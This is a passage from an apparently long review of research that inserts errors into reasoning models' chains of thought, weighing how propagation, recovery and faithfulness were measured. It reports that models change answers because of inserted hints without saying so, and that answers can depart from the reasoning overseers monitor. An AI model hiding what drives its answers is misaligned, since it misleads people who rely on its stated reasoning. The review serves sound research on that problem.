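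Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often a model follows an inserted error. Llama and Gemma were about equally accurate, with Llama right on 55.3% of GSM8K questions and Gemma on 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. But Llama followed the error 12.4% of the time and Gemma 40.9%. Much of that difference must come from the kind of question, the kind of error or how the researchers scored the answers.

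Errors also led to wrong answers more often when they came early. Gemma's answer was wrong after 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4% of those halfway and 22.5% of those three-quarters of the way. This seems to conflict with the claim by Ye and colleagues that a step's influence peaks late in the chain, but they measured the model's confidence as soon as it had read the altered step, while Jia and Mu let the model keep writing. An early error has more steps to spread through, and the propagation rate rose from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more.

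### Separating difficulty from the kind of error

GSM8K was the easiest set for Gemma and the only one on which Jia and Mu had altered the arithmetic, so its low propagation could have come from the easy questions or from the kind of error. To separate the two, they put errors in words into GSM8K chains, asserting a wrong number instead of the wrong option used in the original versions. They also altered the arithmetic in harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task made up of long calculations.

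| | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered arithmetic | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Error in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

For the same kind of error, propagation was higher on the harder task. A logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of propagation, attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. Jia and Mu conclude that difficulty is the dominant factor.

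The four figures in the table don't support such a one-sided conclusion. Difficulty raised propagation by 60.6 percentage points when the researchers altered the arithmetic, but by only 12.1 points when they used words instead. On the hard task, switching from words to arithmetic raised propagation by 45.9 points, so the kind of error mattered a great deal there.

The regression does not detect this because of how the researchers set it up. Its highest difficulty level is multistep arithmetic, and they acknowledge that this level contains only altered arithmetic. Because that level has no errors in words for comparison, the regression can attribute the whole jump to 64.5% to difficulty. It also treats all five errors in words as one kind, although their propagation rates on MMLU ranged from 8.5% to 31.0%. The 98.8% figure is also a share of the variation the regression explains, which may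 be much less than the total variation.

A better reading is that difficulty matters most when the error affects the work the task requires. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions and counting objects, altered arithmetic misled Gemma slightly less often than errors in words did. Jia and Mu explain this similarly, describing the altered numbers as off-topic noise.

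They also varied the size of the numerical errors. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma gave a wrong answer 68.1% of the time when they added 1 to a number, 66.4% when they doubled it, and 64.5% when they doubled it and added 3. On GSM8K the rates were 6.1%, 5.9% and 8.6%. If Gemma checked whether its figures looked plausible, we'd expect it to catch 51 in place of 24 much more often than 25 in place of 24.

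### Llama and the distilled model

The pattern held for Llama, which on all three sets was less accurate than Gemma and followed errors more often. Altered arithmetic misled it about 78% of the time on multistep arithmetic and about 12% on GSM8K.

Errors stated in words didn't work as intended for Llama on GSM8K. In 97.7% of cases, the model wrote nothing after the altered step, apparently because it took the sentence asserting a wrong answer as its final answer. Jia and Mu count these empty continuations as propagation but describe the behaviour as deference and leave them out of their headline results. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a model that stops at the first confident statement isn't reasoning from the error.

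The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer errors, from 2.7% on MMLU to 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its own work, but their experiment doesn't show this. Any effect of reinforcement learning reached the model only indirectly, through distillation. The researchers also edited the numbered steps that the model writes after its long reasoning section has ended. If that reasoning was still in its input, the model could have copied the correct result from there. Its accuracy on GSM8K was only 38.5%, compared with about 85% in public tests. The researchers attribute this gap to always choosing the most probable next token, whereas the model's developers recommend some randomness.

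### How far to trust the labels

Jia and Mu kept only questions the model had first answered correctly. This common filter affects hard tasks more than easy ones. On a hard multiple-choice set, the model will have answered some of the remaining questions correctly by luck or by a narrow margin, and almost any disturbance could change those answers. Inserting a harmless rewording at the same points as the errors would show how often this happens.

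Continuations that went wrong reused more of the inserted words than those that recovered silently, but the differences were small. On GSM8K, the two groups reused 38% and 27% of the words found only in the altered step. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 1.7% and 0.8%, which is weak evidence that the inserted text caused most of the wrong answers there.

A bigger problem is that the paper's labels overstated how often errors propagated on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people independently classified 500 of Gemma's continuations by hand. In a random sample, they found error propagation in 24% of that benchmark's continuations, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. Many of the supposed errors were correct answers that the scoring software had misread, usually by picking up a stray letter "A", on tasks whose answers are words or option letters. Some of the highest recorded rates look especially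 doubtful because they come from tasks with one-word answers, such as formal fallacies (87.1%) and sports understanding (85.1%).

In the random sample, the annotators found propagation in 24% of the continuations from BIG-Bench Hard and 15% of those from MMLU, but with only 25 and 27 continuations, the gap could easily be chance. In a separate check, they confirmed 21 (60%) of 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that the paper had labelled as propagation. If the same share held throughout, the true rate would be about 25% (0.6 × 40.9%), hardly more than the 22.3% on MMLU, where they confirmed all 15 that they checked. Jia and Mu say that the gradient remains but is smaller. The difference between subjects within MMLU does remain. So, probably, does the 64.5% on multistep arithmetic, because software can score whole-number answers more reliably, though the annotators didn't check that experiment.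 But the increase from MMLU to BIG-Bench Hard may be mostly scoring error.

The distinction between silent recovery and explicit correction is much less stable. Jia and Mu first separated the two using keywords such as "wait" and "actually", then replaced this rule with a judge, the language model Claude Haiku. To test the judge, they had it classify the same 15,336 continuations, all of which had ended in a right answer, under four versions of its instructions. The share it labeled silent recovery ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

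Much of the disagreement concerns cases where the model uses the right value without comment. In one example, the inserted step states that "not(True)" is True. Gemma then correctly treats "not(True)" as False when working out the expression, without mentioning the inserted claim. Under the instructions behind the published figures, this counts as a correction because the model has overridden the error in its calculation. The two annotators called it silent recovery. They agreed with each other on 97.4% of continuations but with the paper's three-way labels on only 76%. They reclassified 86 of the paper's 119 explicit corrections as silent recovery, so Gemma's 36.3% rate of explicit correction on MMLU is probably much too high.

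The study measures reactivity, in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, more reliably than receptivity. To assess receptivity, the judge must use what the model wrote after a wrong step to decide whether it recognised the error, and the result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Reactivity is whether the model acted correctly, and the evidence is its final answer, which both annotators classified identically as right or wrong in every case. But this evidence is one-sided, because a model that ignored its reasoning would also keep its original answer.

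### Editing the long drafts of reasoning models

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) edited the long reasoning section itself, which they call the thinking draft. They tested six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on GPQA-Diamond science questions and 88 MMLU questions about global facts. Most of the results below come from drafts written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The results were mostly similar when the models continued their own drafts.

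Their insertions misstate the answer options. Some move every option to a different letter, and others change the content of the option the draft had favoured. The researchers wrote each in two styles. In a *continuing* step, the model appears to check the options again and lists them wrongly. In a *backtracking* step, it appears to change course: "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in." They inserted these steps near the beginning, middle or end of the draft and let the model finish it.

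They then asked another language model whether the draft had explicitly corrected the insertion or followed it. They counted a draft as faithful if it corrected the insertion and kept its conclusion, or followed it and changed its conclusion to match. On average, between 46% and 58% of drafts were faithful on GPQA, depending on the model, and between 49% and 68% on MMLU. The rate was usually higher for backtracking steps than for continuing ones. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, 69% of the drafts with relabelled options were faithful after a backtracking step and 40% after a continuing one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a word like "wait" makes the model reconsider, while it can easily pass over a continuing step.

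Their score measures whether the draft is internally consistent, which is a reasonable aim if people are going to monitor it, but it doesn't measure whether the model responds to reasons. A model could score 100% whether it accepted every false list of options or rejected every one.

All six models scored higher on MMLU than on GPQA, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that simpler tasks lead to greater faithfulness. Jia and Mu used a different measure, which may explain why they found that models depend on their reasoning more on harder tasks. Successful corrections raise the score in Xiong and colleagues' study but lower propagation in Jia and Mu's. The tasks also differ less in difficulty than their labels imply. Global facts, the "simpler" set here, needs little reasoning but is hard for a model that doesn't know the facts. It was the MMLU subject on which Gemma followed errors most often,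 in 53.7% of 54 continuations.

### When the answer departs from the draft

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the final answer follows the finished draft. They changed the draft's conclusion to a wrong option in two ways. In the direct version, they added a bare statement that the wrong option was the best answer. In the plausible version, another language model wrote an argument leading to that option. They then either let the tested model write an explanation before answering or made it answer at once.

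On the science questions in GPQA, R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adopted the bare wrong conclusion 17% of the time when it could explain first and 40% when it had to answer at once. On the global-facts questions, the figures were 74% and 71%. So on the science questions, new reasoning in the explanation often moved the model away from its draft. This is a problem for anyone who monitors only the draft, because the model can still change its answer afterwards.

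Reinforcement learning seems to make models less likely to follow the draft. One of the six, OR1, is R1-32B with further reinforcement learning, so comparing the two comes closer to isolating the effect of that training than Jia and Mu's comparison does. Averaged over all four versions of the test, OR1 followed the altered conclusion 30% of the time on GPQA, compared with 41% for R1-32B. On MMLU, the rates were 50% and 82%.

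Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap by inserting false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning. They tested models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 family on GSM8K. In 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning ended with a wrong result but the final answer was right, compared with less than 2% without an inserted error. In one example, the reasoning concluded with $20 but the model gave the correct answer, $18. The models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases.

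A researcher who read only the reasoning would conclude that these models had followed the error, even though their final answers suggest that they recovered. Jia and Mu score only the final answer, so their silent recovery category can include cases like these, in which the error spreads through most of the text before the model drops it.

### Responsiveness or gullibility

A model that follows an inserted error may be sensibly relying on its chain of thought, or it may be accepting whatever it reads. Relying on an inserted figure is reasonable when the model can't check it, as will often happen with questions about global facts.

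Multistep arithmetic is different, because the whole calculation is in the question and Gemma had already solved it once. It still gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time after a numerical error was inserted, and it explicitly corrected fewer than 1% of the errors. The difficulty of redoing a long calculation is a fair explanation for missing a wrong intermediate result, but a weaker one for missing a wrong number that Gemma could have compared directly with the question.

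Experiments with bare assertions give clearer evidence of gullibility. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models GSM8K solutions whose steps were all correct and led to the right answer, but whose last line stated a wrong one. Models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in 1%.

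Garcia argues that models copying a stated answer distort many experiments with inserted errors. When he corrupted the last third of standard GSM8K solutions, the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model fell by 76 percentage points. After he removed only the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. The model had mostly been copying the answer, so the first result was weak evidence of how it used the steps. Jia and Mu avoid some of this problem by deleting everything after the altered step. But confidence injection puts a wrong answer into the text, and on MMLU it misled Gemma nearly four times as often as denying a factual claim did.

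Garcia's results suggest that larger models stop doing this, but his test used arithmetic, which a larger model can check. R1-32B also has 32 billion parameters, and it adopted a bare wrong conclusion 74% of the time on questions about global facts. Size seems to help a model reject a wrong answer mainly when the model can find the right one another way.

Some models also distinguish between an assertion and an argument. When Xiong and colleagues let the models explain before answering, the two smallest followed bare conclusions more often than argued ones, while the other four followed argued conclusions more often. This held on both sets of questions. On GPQA, for example, a distilled eight-billion-parameter model followed 41% of bare conclusions and 27% of argued ones, while R1-32B followed 17% and 43%. The larger models gave more weight to text that at least looked like a reason, which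 is the best sign of responsiveness to reasons in these experiments. But the arguments were designed to mislead, so giving them more weight led these models to more wrong answers.

A model that rarely follows inserted errors may also ignore inserted reasoning that is correct. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes the reverse experiment, in which researchers inserted the complete correct solution into a model's reasoning as if the model had written it. In some cases the model still almost always gave a wrong answer. Such a model might do well in an experiment that inserts only errors.

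Models can also follow inserted text without reporting it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three reasoning models, and the hints reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain changes caused by extreme hints, the models didn't mention the hint more than 90% of the time. So asking a model why it changed its answer is a poor test of whether it treated the inserted text as a reason.

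To separate responsiveness from both gullibility and stubbornness, researchers could insert good steps and bad steps into the same chains and compare how often the answer follows each:

discrimination = P(answer follows the step | step is sound) − P(answer follows the step | step is unsound)

The sound steps would need to support an answer that the model wouldn't otherwise have given, or we couldn't tell whether it had followed them. A model that followed 90% of sound steps and 20% of unsound ones would score 0.7, the difference between the two rates. A model that followed every step, or ignored every step, would score 0. Jia and Mu's propagation rate measures only how often a model follows unsound steps, so Gemma's 3.9% on GSM8K is compatible with a high score or with a score near zero.

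## Noticing and rejecting a bad step

If a model's answer stays the same after researchers insert an error into its chain of thought, the model may have recognised the error, which would be evidence of receptivity to reasons, or it may never have relied on the altered step. Researchers therefore also test whether models can locate a mistake when asked, and examine what the models write after encountering one.

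### Finding a mistake on request

BIG-Bench Mistake, a benchmark that Tyen and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a model can find the first incorrect step in a chain of thought. Von Recum and colleagues tested several reasoning models on it and compared their scores with those of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning. The table gives the percentage of chains in which some of these models correctly identified the first incorrect step.

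| Model | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Tracking shuffled objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, without long reasoning | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, with long reasoning | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
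| OpenAI o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

Von Recum and colleagues take the results as a sign of "emerging metacognitive capabilities", but the scores support a narrower claim. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the two versions of Qwen3-30B. The reasoning version does much better on brackets, deduction and word sorting. On arithmetic and shuffled objects the two score almost the same, so their large lead over GPT-4 on those tasks probably has little to do with long reasoning. The distilled 70-billion-parameter model does worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and word sorting, which matters because many editing experiments use distilled models.

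The benchmark also makes noticing a mistake easier than it would be in practice, because the prompt includes an instruction to look for one. In an editing experiment, the model has to notice the mistake while solving a problem.

### One bad step in a long chain

In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues altered the nine models' own reasoning on the 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, and collected almost three million chains of thought.

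One of the maths problems concerns a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 9 × 64 − 12 = 564.) Partway through a model's reasoning on a problem like this, the researchers inserted one of the following:

- a correct next step that a different, non-reasoning model had written
- random characters, scattered through the current step until they made up a third of it
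- a paragraph from Wikipedia on an unrelated subject
- an incorrect reasoning step
- an invented mathematical "fact"
- the opening of a chain of thought about something else

A seventh edit reworded the whole chain up to that point and so tests something different.

Most models recovered from a wrong step almost every time. When the researchers edited the chain of thought 30% of the way through, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer in 99.3% of cases for QwQ-32B, 94.0% for a distilled eight-billion-parameter model and 65.3% for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter one. Early edits reduced recovery more than late ones. The strongest models also recovered from repeated errors. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B stayed above 99% after five wrong steps in one chain, with their own reasoning in between.

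The researchers also had one model finish another's altered chain. QwQ-32B reached the right answer in 97.1% of the chains that the smallest model had begun, while the smallest model did so in 67.1% of the chains that QwQ-32B had begun. So recovery depends mostly on which model finishes the chain, and only slightly on which model wrote the earlier steps.

These figures are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of noticing than they seem. All nine models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters, had already solved every problem, so the problems were easy for the 32-billion-parameter models, and Jia and Mu found that errors spread least on easy questions. Success rates were also similar whatever the researchers inserted, which would happen if a model ignored the inserted text and continued its solution, or if it judged each insertion on its merits.

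For the two-digit problem, von Recum and colleagues print an example of an "incorrect" step that is correct. It gives the new number as 500 plus the original, and as 12 less than nine times the original, which matches the problem statement exactly. If other "incorrect" steps were also correct, some of the recoveries involved no error to recover from.

The continuations themselves are better evidence. For the same problem, the researchers inserted the invented fact that nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. A distilled 14-billion-parameter model replied, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the figure of 12 in the question. When the researchers inserted a correct step instead, the model also wrote "Wait", but it tried the step on the number 23 and accepted it. The model hesitated both times and then decided for a relevant reason,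 as a receptive model should, though the researchers selected these examples.

### Expressions of doubt

To see how common such reactions were, von Recum and colleagues had another language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt. Its labels agreed well with those of four human annotators. In unedited reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. After an edit, that share rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. The rise was smallest after the harmless edits.

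Irrelevant insertions such as random characters and Wikipedia text also set off strong doubt. The models were therefore reacting at least partly to text that didn't belong there, and not only to text that was false. The lengths of the continuations fit this. Models usually wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original chain after a wrong step, but 53% to 665% more after a stray Wikipedia paragraph. (The exception, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as usual even after a correct step, so the edit can't explain the increase.)

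Von Recum and colleagues call doubt an important recovery mechanism. Chains that reached the right answer contained slightly more of it, but the correlation was weak. They tested the idea more directly on the logic problems by adding the word "Wait" after each edit. This raised the success rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit inserted unrelated reasoning a tenth of the way through the chain, and by 6.7 points when it did so nine-tenths of the way through. After a wrong step or an invented fact, the gain was about one point at most, perhaps because most models were already recovering from these errors and had little room to improve.

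Spontaneous doubt can look much less useful. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning on maths, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. They searched over a million chains of thought for places where the model changed its approach midway, often with a phrase such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". These shifts appeared in about 6.3% of chains, didn't become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy.

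A model is likely to change course more often on problems it finds hard, so the last finding doesn't show that the shifts did harm. But it is evidence against reading every "wait" as a sign that the model has noticed a problem. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told a model to reconsider in cases of high uncertainty, accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose by 8.4 points. This suggests the models could benefit from reconsidering, but didn't reliably do it on their own when it would have helped.

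### A flawed argument for another answer

In RFEval, Han and colleagues made a much larger edit. They placed an entire argument for a wrong answer at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, each with a subtle flaw, and GPT-5 screened them for plausibility. The researchers then tested twelve open reasoning models on the 7,186 questions that remained, which covered seven kinds of task.

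Their score depends on which answer each part of the output supports. S(x) is the answer that text x supports. In an ordinary run, the model writes reasoning r and gives answer a. In the altered run, it starts from the flawed argument f, writes new reasoning r*, and gives answer a*.

A run has *stance consistency* if each part supports the same answer as the part before it, or else names a specific flaw in that earlier part. In the altered run, the sequence begins with the flawed argument, so the model has to deal with it one way or the other. The reasoning has *causal influence* if S(r*) ≠ S(r) or S(a*) ≠ S(a), meaning that the flawed argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Han and colleagues count an output as faithful only if

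both runs are consistent, and S(r*) ≠ S(r) or S(a*) ≠ S(a).

They score only cases where the flawed argument disagrees with the model's ordinary reasoning, because otherwise an unchanged answer would tell them nothing.

The consistency condition lets a model change its mind as long as it says why. If the reasoning argues for 6% and the answer is 7.2% with no explanation, a reader can't tell why they differ. A sentence such as "the question gives 24%, not 20%" explains the change and is some evidence that the model treated the discrepancy as a reason. Han and colleagues require the model to identify a particular premise or step, so "Wait, let me check" alone wouldn't count. This makes their test of noticing stricter than counting sentences that express doubt, but also harder to score. Two people judging whether a model had identified a flaw agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.70, where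 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the o3 model that did the scoring agreed with people about as well as they did with each other.

By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. The models ranged from 73.3% faithful (Qwen3-32B) to 26.1% (Magistral-Small).

### How the score treats a model that is right

The definitions have an odd consequence when a model recognizes that the inserted argument is wrong. In the earlier television question, with 6% among the options, the model normally reaches 7.2% in its reasoning and gives that as its answer. The researchers then insert an argument for 6%.

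| What the model does next | Consistent? | Causal influence? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument and answers 6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Points out the false figure, reasons to 7.2% and answers 7.2% | Yes | No | No |
| Reasons to 7.2% and answers 7.2% without mentioning the argument's flaw | No | No | No |
| Reasons to 6%, then answers 7.2% without comment | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons to 6%, then points out the mistake and answers 7.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

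The model in the second row reasons carefully, as it should, but counts as unfaithful because its conclusion doesn't change. The model in the last row accepts the error and retracts it late, yet counts as faithful, as does a model that accepts the error and never retracts it. Han and colleagues want to know whether the stated reasoning governs the answer. An unchanged answer can't prove that it does, but an explicit rebuttal of the error is also part of the stated reasoning.

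This probably doesn't account for much of the 49.7%. Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency in the altered run, and they describe explicit self-correction as relatively rare. If the altered run is consistent and the model never names a flaw, every part of it, including the final answer, agrees with the flawed argument. Since self-correction is rare, most of the other half, the "faithful" outputs, must be cases in which the model followed a bad argument to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge such cases and call them "faithfully wrong". A high RFEval score is therefore mostly a bad sign about whether a model notices flaws.

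This changes how the results by task look. For each task, the table shows the twelve models' average score, Qwen3-32B's score, and the average number of tokens Qwen3-32B wrote with and without the flawed argument.

| Task | Average faithful, all models | Qwen3-32B faithful | Tokens, ordinary run | Tokens, after the flawed argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal decisions | 70.2% | 89.9% | 2,117 | 385 |
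| Logical reasoning | 58.3% | 88.6% | 1,608 | 47 |
| Judging scientific papers | 58.0% | 91.5% | 596 | 217 |
| Checking claims against tables | 57.9% | 89.8% | 955 | 72 |
| Questions on biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 77.7% | 543 | 156 |
| Mathematics | 28.1% | 47.9% | 1,246 | 902 |
| Writing code | 24.2% | 24.7% | 8,845 | 7,453 |

Han and colleagues explain the low scores in maths and code by saying that models must fix any local error before they can finish reasoning, so they correct themselves silently, while legal and similar questions allow more than one defensible argument. The token counts suggest a simpler account, that a model that keeps working has a chance to find the right answer, whether or not it ever says what was wrong. On logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B wrote 47 tokens after reading the flawed argument and stopped. On maths and code, where it followed the argument least, it kept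 most of its usual working.

The flawed arguments may also have been less convincing in those two tasks. In a small check, human reviewers judged that 65% of the arguments about code and 75% of those about maths met the researchers' standards, compared with 95% or more for the other five tasks.

Differences between models can be as large as differences between tasks. On the logic puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 88.6% and GPT-OSS-120B scored 8.6%. GPT-OSS models tended to switch to a different position right after the flawed argument, without saying what was wrong with the argument. But GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the best models at locating mistakes when asked. It seems to be hard to mislead but poor at explaining why it rejects an argument, and it ranks near the bottom on RFEval.

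The same ambiguity affects Han and colleagues' finding about training. They compared versions of two seven-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, the models scored 60.1% and 61.4%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the scores to 46.3% and 50.9%. Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour correct final answers and a proper format, so training doesn't teach the model to keep its reasoning and answer consistent.

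That may be right, but some of the drop could come from models becoming harder to mislead without becoming more open about it. RFEval's combined score would fall in either case. Xiong and colleagues compared two related models and found that the one with extra reinforcement learning followed a planted conclusion less often, which fits the second explanation. Reinforcement learning applied to MiMo without the supervised stage also barely changed its score (58.7%, against 59.3% for the base model), so this kind of training does not always lower the score.

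### Recovery without a stated correction

Phan and colleagues tried to find out whether a model that recovers from an error without mentioning it has noticed the error. Their distilled DeepSeek-R1 models often gave the right answer after reasoning to a wrong total. They argue that the models had detected the error internally, and they call this a "hidden critique ability".

They first considered two rival explanations. The model might have memorised the answers to public benchmark questions, so they wrote new questions of the same kind, and the pattern persisted. The model might also have ignored its reasoning and solved the question afresh when answering. To test this, they hid the question from the model at the answering stage and, in a separate test, made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The pattern persisted in both tests, which makes the second explanation less likely,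 though the reasoning may have repeated enough of the question's figures for the model to redo the sum from them.

They then looked inside the models. For each of 1,000 questions they recorded the internal activations, h, while the model wrote its final answer, once after clean reasoning and once after corrupted reasoning from which it had recovered. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. The average difference between them gives a direction in the model's activations, which Phan and colleagues call the critique vector:

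v = average over questions of ( h after corrupted reasoning − h after clean reasoning ).

Adding a multiple of v to the activations in a new run made the models better at spotting mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the words most strongly associated with v included "Wait", "however" and "but".

Near-perfect classification is weak evidence on its own, because only one set of answers follows text with errors in it, and the classifier might be detecting just that difference. Phan and colleagues reply that the model's internal states also differ between recovered and unrecovered answers, even when the same corrupted reasoning precedes both. The steering result is stronger, because a direction that only recorded odd text would have no obvious reason to improve error detection. This is some of the best evidence that a model can detect that a step is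 bad without writing that it is, so counts of explicit corrections probably understate how often models detect errors.

How openly a model corrects itself varies between model families. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models rarely corrected the false sums in their reasoning. Qwen3-4B, half the size of the smallest of them, recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases on the grade-school problems and 81.9% on harder competition problems. It recovered silently in 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively. Reasoning models can therefore correct themselves openly, and size alone doesn't explain why some rarely do.

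### A model's own errors

Almost all of these experiments use errors that someone else wrote, but a model's own errors are much harder for it to catch.

Phan and colleagues also ran their models without inserting errors. When the distilled models' own reasoning ended in a wrong result on the grade-school problems, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time, going by the proportions they report. When an inserted error led to the wrong result, the final answer was right well over half the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because models tend to go wrong unprompted on the questions they find hardest. But the gap is very large, and they conclude that the critique behaviour almost disappears in natural reasoning.

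Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar gap when they tried to teach self-correction directly. They trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the errors from the training loss so that the models would learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

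The models learned to spot planted errors but mostly failed to spot natural ones. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural errors, which were made by a version of Qwen trained only on clean solutions. On multiplication, the Gemma model recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them. The models often announced a mistake and then repeated it. Final accuracy barely improved on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

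Wu and colleagues tested whether the models missed their own errors because the planted ones were unrealistic. In multiplication, they drew 10,000 planted errors at each of 100 points where a model had gone wrong. In at least 95% of cases, these included the exact error the model had made. So the models had seen the right kinds of mistake in training, but they hadn't learned to spot a mistake in the particular place where they were prone to make it.

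Who wrote an error makes no difference in itself, but a model's own errors occur where its calculation goes wrong, and it will often need that same calculation to notice them. A planted error usually falls on a step the model would have got right, so the model can easily compare it with the correct value. If this is right, experiments with planted errors will tend to overstate how well models catch their own.

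Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, made the planted errors harder. They reward one copy of a model for rewriting part of a correct chain of thought so that a second copy fails, while the second copy tries to reach the right answer anyway. The errors therefore get more damaging as the second copy improves. Training also encourages the second copy to imitate repairs the model has written itself, because a stronger model's repairs tend to be ones it would hardly ever write. Li and colleagues report that this made four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters much better at finding and repairing errors, which training on Wu and colleagues' fixed set of errors had mostly failed to do.

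### Doubt that comes from outside

If models rarely correct their own errors, they may be unable to detect them, or they may detect them and fail to act. Theron (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*. The distinction is close to Fischer and Ravizza's between receptivity and reactivity.

Theron tested four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, on maths problems. After each step, the model had to give its confidence, as a percentage, in that step and in everything so far being right. Theron kept problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each failed attempt. On a test set with known errors, Claude found the exact step 85% of the time.

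The models almost never noticed their mistakes. At the first mistake, their average reported confidence that they were on track was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at fewer than 2% of errors for three of the models, and at 8.7% for Llama. Theron also measured how well stated confidence separated wrong steps from sound ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When comparing steps at the same position in the solution, the scores ranged from 0.500 to 0.561.

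Theron then cut the solution off right after the wrong step, changed the model's stated confidence to 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. He did the same after correct steps from successful attempts.

| Model | Solved after a wrong step: "95%" | Solved after a wrong step: "10%" | Solved after a correct step: "95%" | Solved after a correct step: "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
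| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A low confidence figure made all four models more likely to recover from an error, but also more likely to abandon a correct solution. When Theron added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence fell below 50%, Llama and Phi-4 responded to the number and hardly at all to whether the step was wrong. Llama went back over its work in 92.3% of continuations after a wrong step and 91.7% after a correct one. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%.

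So the models could act on doubt, but the doubt had to come from somewhere else. Whether adding it does any good depends on how often it lands on a real error. If a low figure raises success by G points after a wrong step and lowers it by L points after a correct one, then it helps overall only if the share of flagged steps that are really wrong is greater than

L / (G + L).

For Llama, G is 10.2 and L is 13.0, so more than 56% of the flags would have to be right. An outside checker might reach that accuracy, but the models' own stated confidence was close to chance.

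Even with the doubt supplied, no model solved more than 43% of the problems after a wrong step, whatever the prompt. Theron concludes that the bottleneck is detecting errors, not repairing them, but repair also limited these models.

### Why recovery differs so much

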